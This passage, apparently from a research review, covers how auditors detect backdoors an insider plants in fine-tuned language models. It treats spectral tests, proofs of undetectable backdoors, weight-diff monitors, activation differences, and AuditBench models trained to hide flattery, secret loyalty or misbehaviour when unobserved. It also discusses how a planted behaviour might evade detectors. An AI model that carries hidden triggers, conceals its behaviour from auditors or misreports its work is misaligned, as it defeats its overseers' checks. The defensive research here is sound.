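Another of Altaf's experiments gives the best evidence that what a model learns need not show in its spectrum. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the answer people preferred in each pair. Altaf then trained a control on the same pairs, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half, so the control had no overall preference to learn.

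| | Real labels | Half the labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred answer on new pairs | 65% | 51% |
| Stable rank of the update | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Energy in the strongest direction | 5.8% | 5.7% |

The two models' updates had almost the same spectrum, even though only one model learned people's preferences. The updates' 16 strongest output directions overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as those of two runs with real labels and different seeds (0.28). If corrupting a few thousand labels can determine whether a model learns a preference without much changing the update's spectrum, an insider might plant a preference with equally little effect on it.

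The analogy is limited because the preferences were weak and the model was small, while a backdoor has to produce a specific response reliably whenever the trigger appears. The two runs also shared the half of the pairs that Altaf left unchanged. Their stable ranks differed by 0.002, compared with 0.001 between the two seeds with real labels, and a few runs aren't enough to tell whether an auditor could use such a small difference to separate the groups.

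A planted behaviour does need an update of some minimum size. When a matrix receives an input x, the update changes its output by ΔWx, and the length of that change can't exceed the update's largest singular value times the length of x. If a backdoor has to move the output by a distance d on inputs of length ℓ, then:

σ₁(ΔW) ≥ d/ℓ

In the toy model, the triggered input (2, 1) has a length of about 2.24 and the backdoor moves the output by 3, so the update's largest singular value must be at least 3 / 2.24, or about 1.34. This would expose the backdoor only if legitimate updates usually had a smaller largest singular value. In a deep network, small changes to many matrices can also combine to produce the backdoor, so the minimum for any one matrix may be very low.

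In the adapter studies, planted behaviours shifted the statistics of some adapters enough for a detector to find them, which is evidence against the idea that a malicious update could look like legitimate training. But an attacker who tries to hide these shifts may be able to avoid them. There is little research on attackers who know about a detector, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call robustness against them an open problem.

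There is even less evidence about full fine-tuning. Kaneko used it to plant working backdoors in four models with seven to nine billion weights, but measured the models' behaviour, not their spectra. A direct test of the premise would compare the spectra of many such models with those of clean models that had the same training in every other respect.

### Proofs about undetectable backdoors

A mathematical proof could show that no detector would work, which failed detectors can never do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides such a proof for some kinds of model. In its scenario, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The classifier seems to work normally, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

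Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They prove that undetectable backdoors exist in these cases:

| What the auditor can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier but not read its weights | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
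| Read all the weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Read all the weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on such functions existing. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and they underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data when the pattern involves only a few of the variables. Cosine and ReLU are functions the hidden layer applies to its inputs.

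An efficient algorithm can compute singular values, so any efficient spectral test that reliably found these backdoors would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If they are right, the theorem disproves the claim that every backdoor must leave a mark that an auditor with the weights could find in practice.

The results of Goldwasser and colleagues don't settle the case of fine-tuned transformers. Their white-box results, which assume the auditor can read the weights, cover networks whose hidden layer is random and fixed, so that only the output layer is trained. In a transformer, gradient descent has already trained every layer before fine-tuning begins. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their theorem for any classifier would cover a transformer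 used as one, but it assumes the auditor can't read the weights, and they made no effort to hide that backdoor from an auditor who can.

An auditor checking an insider's update also has the original model and can compute the update exactly, an advantage the theorem doesn't cover. The white-box backdoors depend on the company tampering with the random numbers used in training. If the client supplied those numbers and could verify that the company had used them, the company couldn't plant a backdoor this way.

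Kaneko proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples can't install a trigger rule that is computationally hard to learn for a defender with equally many labelled examples. The model has to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, so the defender could repeat the training and recover the rule about as accurately.

Kaneko tested this with rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender given as much data recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn, both the models and the defender stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

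This result concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the auditor already has examples of triggered inputs. It also doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights or controls the random numbers. But an insider who can only corrupt the training labels can't rely on cryptography to keep the trigger secret once an auditor has enough of these examples.

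### How much legitimate updates vary

Even if planting a behaviour leaves a mark, the insider could go unnoticed if honest runs differ from one another by more than that mark. They appear to differ widely. Altaf measured the updates in thirteen pairs of published models. Even without the three pairs whose results rounding may have distorted, stable rank ranged from 0.039 to 0.280 of the maximum, a sevenfold difference.

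The type of training is one reason for such differences. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on maths problems in Qwen3-8B:

| | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights effectively unchanged | 8.1% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of the leading directions in one typical layer | Above 10° | Below 0.5° |
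| Relative change in the singular values of W | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Stable rank of the update during training | Rose | Fell |

Their comparison isn't quite even, because supervised training started from the base model and reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) addresses this by also comparing two models trained separately from the same base, Qwen3-14B, to similar maths ability. Reinforcement learning again preserved the leading directions much better. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports the same pattern.

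The number of weights that reinforcement learning changes is less certain. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that it changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, although the updates had nearly full rank. *What Broke & Why* counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its group. By that measure, reinforcement learning changed none of the weights in either of two large models, one trained with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning.

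Rounding can also leave most weights unchanged. Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which is too coarse to record very small changes. When Altaf first fine-tuned models with the weights stored this way, 77% to 98% of them never changed, even though none of the training was reinforcement learning. An auditor who finds most weights unchanged therefore cannot conclude that the developer used reinforcement learning.

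Reinforcement learning can also leave a spectrum that looks suspicious. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a common pattern in reinforcement learning updates: one large singular value, then a rapid drop, then a slow, nearly linear decline. Designers of backdoor detectors have treated a dominant direction as a sign of tampering. The large singular value doesn't hold most of the update's energy, so it might not trigger those detectors, but a detector calibrated only on supervised training could mistakenly flag legitimate reinforcement learning.

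The contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training persists when both use LoRA. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models. Under reinforcement learning, the updates became more concentrated at every learning rate. Under supervised training, they began to spread out after about 25 steps at moderate learning rates, but became more concentrated at very low or very high ones.

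To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. Training on a model's own correct answers instead of reference answers gave the same pattern as ordinary supervised training. The pattern switched when they took each answer's reward and subtracted the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, as their reinforcement-learning method does. One term in the reward formula can therefore give two legitimate training runs on the same problems different spectral trends.

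Developers often use supervised training and reinforcement learning in sequence, which can hide the smaller change. *GRRR* (2026) reports that supervised training accounts for nearly all of the combined update, and that the reinforcement-learning update is almost at right angles to the supervised one. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that the supervised update was 9.8% of the size of the weights, while the reinforcement-learning update was under 0.5%. If the two are at right angles, the combined update is at most √(9.8² + 0.5²), or 9.81%, of the size of the weights. Without the checkpoint saved between the stages, an auditor would barely see the reinforcement-learning stage, let alone anything an insider had added to it.

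This variation helps the insider only if the auditor has to allow for it. The auditor usually knows a run's base model, type of training, data and settings, and can compare its update with those from runs that share them. Altaf repeated several full fine-tuning runs with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank of the supervised, Wikipedia and code updates changed by at most 0.0014 from values of about 0.095 (about 1.5%). In SmolLM2-360M, it changed by at most 0.0003 between repeats, while switching the data from Wikipedia to code changed it by 0.014, more than 40 times as much.

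A stable rank of 0.11 would therefore be unremarkable among published models but well outside the range of repeated runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The comparison is reliable only if the runs were trained in closely matching ways, because training on code for more steps raised that model's stable rank from 0.094 to 0.114 without any tampering. Altaf also ran only two seeds of each kind on small models, which is too few to set a reliable limit. Whether an insider could hide a planted behaviour within ordinary variation depends on how closely repeated runs agree in a large model with several stages of training, and on how far the behaviour would move the model's spectrum, both of which are still unknown.

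## What an auditor can examine beyond singular values

An auditor who reduces an update to its singular values throws away the directions that go with them. For an input x, the update changes a matrix's output by:

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The input direction v₁ determines what the update responds to, the output direction u₁ determines what it adds, and σ₁ determines how strongly. The spectrum contains only the σ values.

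In the toy model with a safe and an unsafe answer, the harmless update and the backdoor had the same spectrum. An auditor can distinguish them by their input directions, which are (1, 0), the ordinary request, for the harmless update and (0, 1), the trigger, for the backdoor.

The toy model is easy to interpret because each coordinate has a known meaning. In a real model, a direction is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the auditor has to work out what it represents. If two singular values are equal, their individual directions aren't well defined, because any rotation of them describes the update equally well. In a diffuse update with closely spaced singular values, examining a group of directions is therefore safer than interpreting one alone.

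### Turning a direction into words

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. At the end, the model multiplies the list by a final matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Some weight matrices add their output directly to the residual stream. An auditor can multiply one of their output directions by the same final matrix to see which tokens that direction would make more likely.

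Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried this on adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, where the backdoor's payload was the word "HACKED":

1. They took the update to the attention output matrix in layer 21 and found its strongest singular direction.
2. They converted the direction into token scores and listed the 20 highest.
3. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACK", or 21 if the list had none.

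| Adapters | Average position of the payload | Smallest possible share with the payload in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 21.0 | 0% |
| 1% of training data poisoned | 20.35 | 3% |
| 3% poisoned | 9.59 | 57% |
| 5% poisoned | 4.75 | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the averages, which count a payload missing from the list as place 21. A payload in first place is 20 places below that, the largest possible difference. An average of 4.75 is 16.25 below 21, so at least 16.25/20, or about 81%, of the adapters must have the payload somewhere in the list.

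The strongest direction often pointed almost directly to the payload in heavily poisoned adapters, but usually not in lightly poisoned ones. The researchers' statistical detector still classified every test adapter correctly, including the lightly poisoned ones. The token list is therefore more useful for explaining why an adapter looks suspicious than for ruling out poisoning in one that doesn't.

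The researchers also knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice a strange word among 20 tokens. The auditor should also read the lowest-scoring tokens, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. A backdoor that works through an ordinary answer might put nothing strange in either list. The test covered only one matrix in one model, so it is better evidence that directions can be readable than that they usually are.

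### Finding the inputs that activate a direction

Another way to interpret a direction is to run text through the model and see which inputs activate it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used this idea in *Watch the Weights* to build a monitor that needs the original and fine-tuned weights but none of the fine-tuning data.

The monitor computes ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers. As the model processes ordinary text, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each token. It records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. If an input produces a similarity outside a direction's range, the monitor raises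 an alarm and widens the range to include the new value.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If n ordinary inputs come from the same source, the latest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1 in n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take 256,000 inputs. Fewer will usually be enough, because one unusual input often falls outside the ranges of several directions at once.

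Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They used three trigger designs in both LoRA and fully fine-tuned models. The table shows how many triggered inputs the monitor had flagged by the end of the model's answer, and how many ordinary chats it flagged by mistake.

| Trigger design | LoRA, flagged | LoRA, false alarms | Full, flagged | Full, false alarms |
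|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 0.36% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Composite | 100% | 0.38% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Multi-trigger | 66.7% | 0.24% | 93.3% | 0.60% |

The monitor also flagged every triggered input for two other LoRA backdoors, and 99.8% for five models that an attacker had poisoned during reinforcement learning. BEAT, which does not use the weights, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered inputs on those five models at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

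Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their detection rate as 93% to 100%, but their results also include a rate of 66.7%. They think the monitor missed inputs in that test because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats and had already widened the normal ranges. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

These results matter for the question of an insider because the statistical detectors had been tested only on adapters, and here the leading directions of a full update also revealed the backdoor. The comparison between training methods was not controlled, since another group trained the LoRA models, while Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned ones and averaged over 15 checkpoints for each trigger design. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning spreads a backdoor too thinly to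 find.

In one of the models poisoned during reinforcement learning, a direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A detector that measured only the leading singular value could have missed it.

The monitor flags inputs, but an auditor usually has to judge a model before anyone has used the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this kind of audit by running a million conversations through three popular chat models. For each direction, another language model summarised the conversations that activated that direction most and least. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo and Llama had one or two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

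The same test also missed political content, which made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples that the researchers sampled but appeared in no direction's summary. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. It is more reliable as an alarm after deployment, although a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would still produce 5,000 alarms per million messages.

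The monitor usually needs the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Comparing the activations of the two models

A behaviour may depend on small changes to many matrices, none of which stands out alone. An auditor can measure the combined effect of all the changes up to a given layer by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' activations at that layer.

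Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at the middle layer and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens. To interpret each average difference, they converted it into tokens. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered an ordinary prompt, which pushed the answer towards whatever the difference represented.

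The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One model had trained on documents containing false facts about baking. Its difference produced the word "culinary", and when that difference was added to the activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about baking a cake.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models, which ranged from one billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An AI agent tried to work out what each model had learned, either using the activation differences or only by chatting with the original and fine-tuned models.

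| Evidence for the agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One model in 33 would be 3%, so the 1% probably counts something other than whole models.)

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and substituted the original model's values. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

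Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data substantially weakened the traces, even when there was only a tenth as much web text as original data. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, although this effect was large in only one of the three tested. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

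An insider who adds a behaviour to a planned training run would already be mixing it with other data, which may make these traces much fainter. None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. A clear trace is good evidence that a model trained heavily on one subject, but finding no trace does little to rule out a small planted part of a larger dataset.

The method could still help an auditor who lacks the checkpoint from just before a suspicious stage, at least when that stage is narrow and comes last. Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with the version from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the later training on false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as it did when the difference included only the false-fact training.

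### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An auditor can also question the model directly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it.

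An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, a generous standard. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models trained on documents but were less useful overall. None of them compared the model with its original, which a developer investigating an insider could do.

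Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in the Llama models with a rank-64 adapter, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning makes a hidden behaviour harder to find. No published audit seems to have planted the same hidden goals with both methods and compared success rates. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) gives a weak reason to expect similar rates. It traced the internal components and connections that models used for particular tasks, and found that they changed in very similar ways under LoRA and full fine-tuning, but these were ordinary tasks that didn't involve hiding anything.

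A newer method tests how easily a model learns to show a suspected behaviour openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a copy of the suspect model on obvious examples of the behaviour, but allow only a small random share p of the trainable weights to change. If the model already has the behaviour, it should need less training to show it. They measure this as:

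R = behaviour score after training a share p / behaviour score after training all the trainable weights

The share matters because training too few weights teaches the model nothing, while training too many teaches the behaviour to any model.

The researchers first tested five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. None of ten existing techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour could distinguish these models from matched controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five. The researchers then trained each model on all five behaviours, without a control. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behaviour almost fully and the other four behaviours much less.

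The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they came from, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. An auditor investigating an insider would also have the original checkpoint to use as a control. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open model, R was 0.64 for claiming to have run code it had not run, and zero for two behaviours that a large search for prompts had failed to find.

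Kane and colleagues chose the seven AuditBench models partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so the method may work less well on harder cases. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour before testing for it, but does not have to guess the trigger. The researchers did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and they say its practical value is still uncertain.

If the suspected behaviour has a trigger, an auditor can try many possible triggers and look for unusual changes in the answers. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the trigger was a reference to a numbered internet standard, beginning "per RFC". Other RFC references also activated the backdoor in 96% of prompts, but similar references to other standards did so in only 17%. An auditor would therefore need to guess something close to the trigger to find this backdoor, but not the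 exact phrase. Lelle's behavioural detector separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly when some test phrases were close to the trigger. Without such phrases, its AUC was about 0.92, and it caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms among the four clean ones.

### Training records and repeated runs

Training records narrow the reference class to the updates that one particular run could have produced. An auditor can first check the original checkpoint's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, to confirm that they are subtracting the right weights. The declared recipe then specifies the training method, rank, scale, learning rate and number of steps.

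These settings affect both the typical result of honest runs and how much those runs vary. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers with LoRA using 15 random seeds. Changing only the learning rate reduced the standard deviation of their accuracy from 1.99 percentage points to 0.65. An auditor who used the wrong learning rate for comparison runs could therefore misjudge how unusual the suspect run was.

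The data may reveal the planted examples directly, depending on how much there is to read. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and got a backdoor that worked every time. Someone who read 100 of those 571 examples at random would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned. If 25 were hidden among a million, reading 10,000 would give only a 22% chance. (Whether 25 would be enough to plant a backdoor in such a large dataset is a separate question.)

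An auditor can repeat the training run on the recorded data to test whether the records are complete. If the result doesn't match the saved model, someone may have changed the weights or used data that the records leave out. But if the recorded data includes the poisoned examples, the retrained model will learn the same backdoor and match the saved one. To test the data itself, the auditor needs to repeat the run on data from a trusted source.

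Lelle's random seed controlled the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. In this second kind of rerun, if the trusted dataset has fewer examples than the suspect one, the same seed will generally put them in a different order. The auditor would have to fix the order explicitly, or the comparison would mix the effect of the suspicious examples with the effect of the different order.

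Two training runs with identical data and settings may not match exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel and don't always combine the results in the same order, so tiny differences can appear and grow during training.

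A rerun can still match exactly. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the researchers retrained one fully fine-tuned classifier with the same seed and got exactly the same probabilities on every test example, even though they had not forced the software to use a fixed order of operations. They warn that reruns are not guaranteed to match, and one small classifier is little evidence about a large language model trained on many processors. Where exact matches aren't possible, the auditor has to measure how much honest reruns differ before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

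That measurement can be expensive. Suppose the auditor makes n honest reruns with new seeds and compares one statistic, such as the spread of norms. If the suspect run is also honest, it is as likely as any other run to have the highest value, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). With four reruns this is 20%, and reducing it to 5% takes 19 reruns. That many may be affordable for a small adapter, but they would cost much more for a large model.

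An auditor could also replay only parts of a training run. If the developer saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and the optimiser's state at each, the auditor could start from any checkpoint and check whether training leads to the next one. Replaying 20 randomly chosen segments would take about a fifth of the original computation. If undeclared changes affected five of the 100 segments, the sample would have a 68% chance of including at least one of them, but if they affected only one segment, the chance would be 20%. Rounding differences also have less time to grow in a short segment, so a mismatch is easier to interpret.
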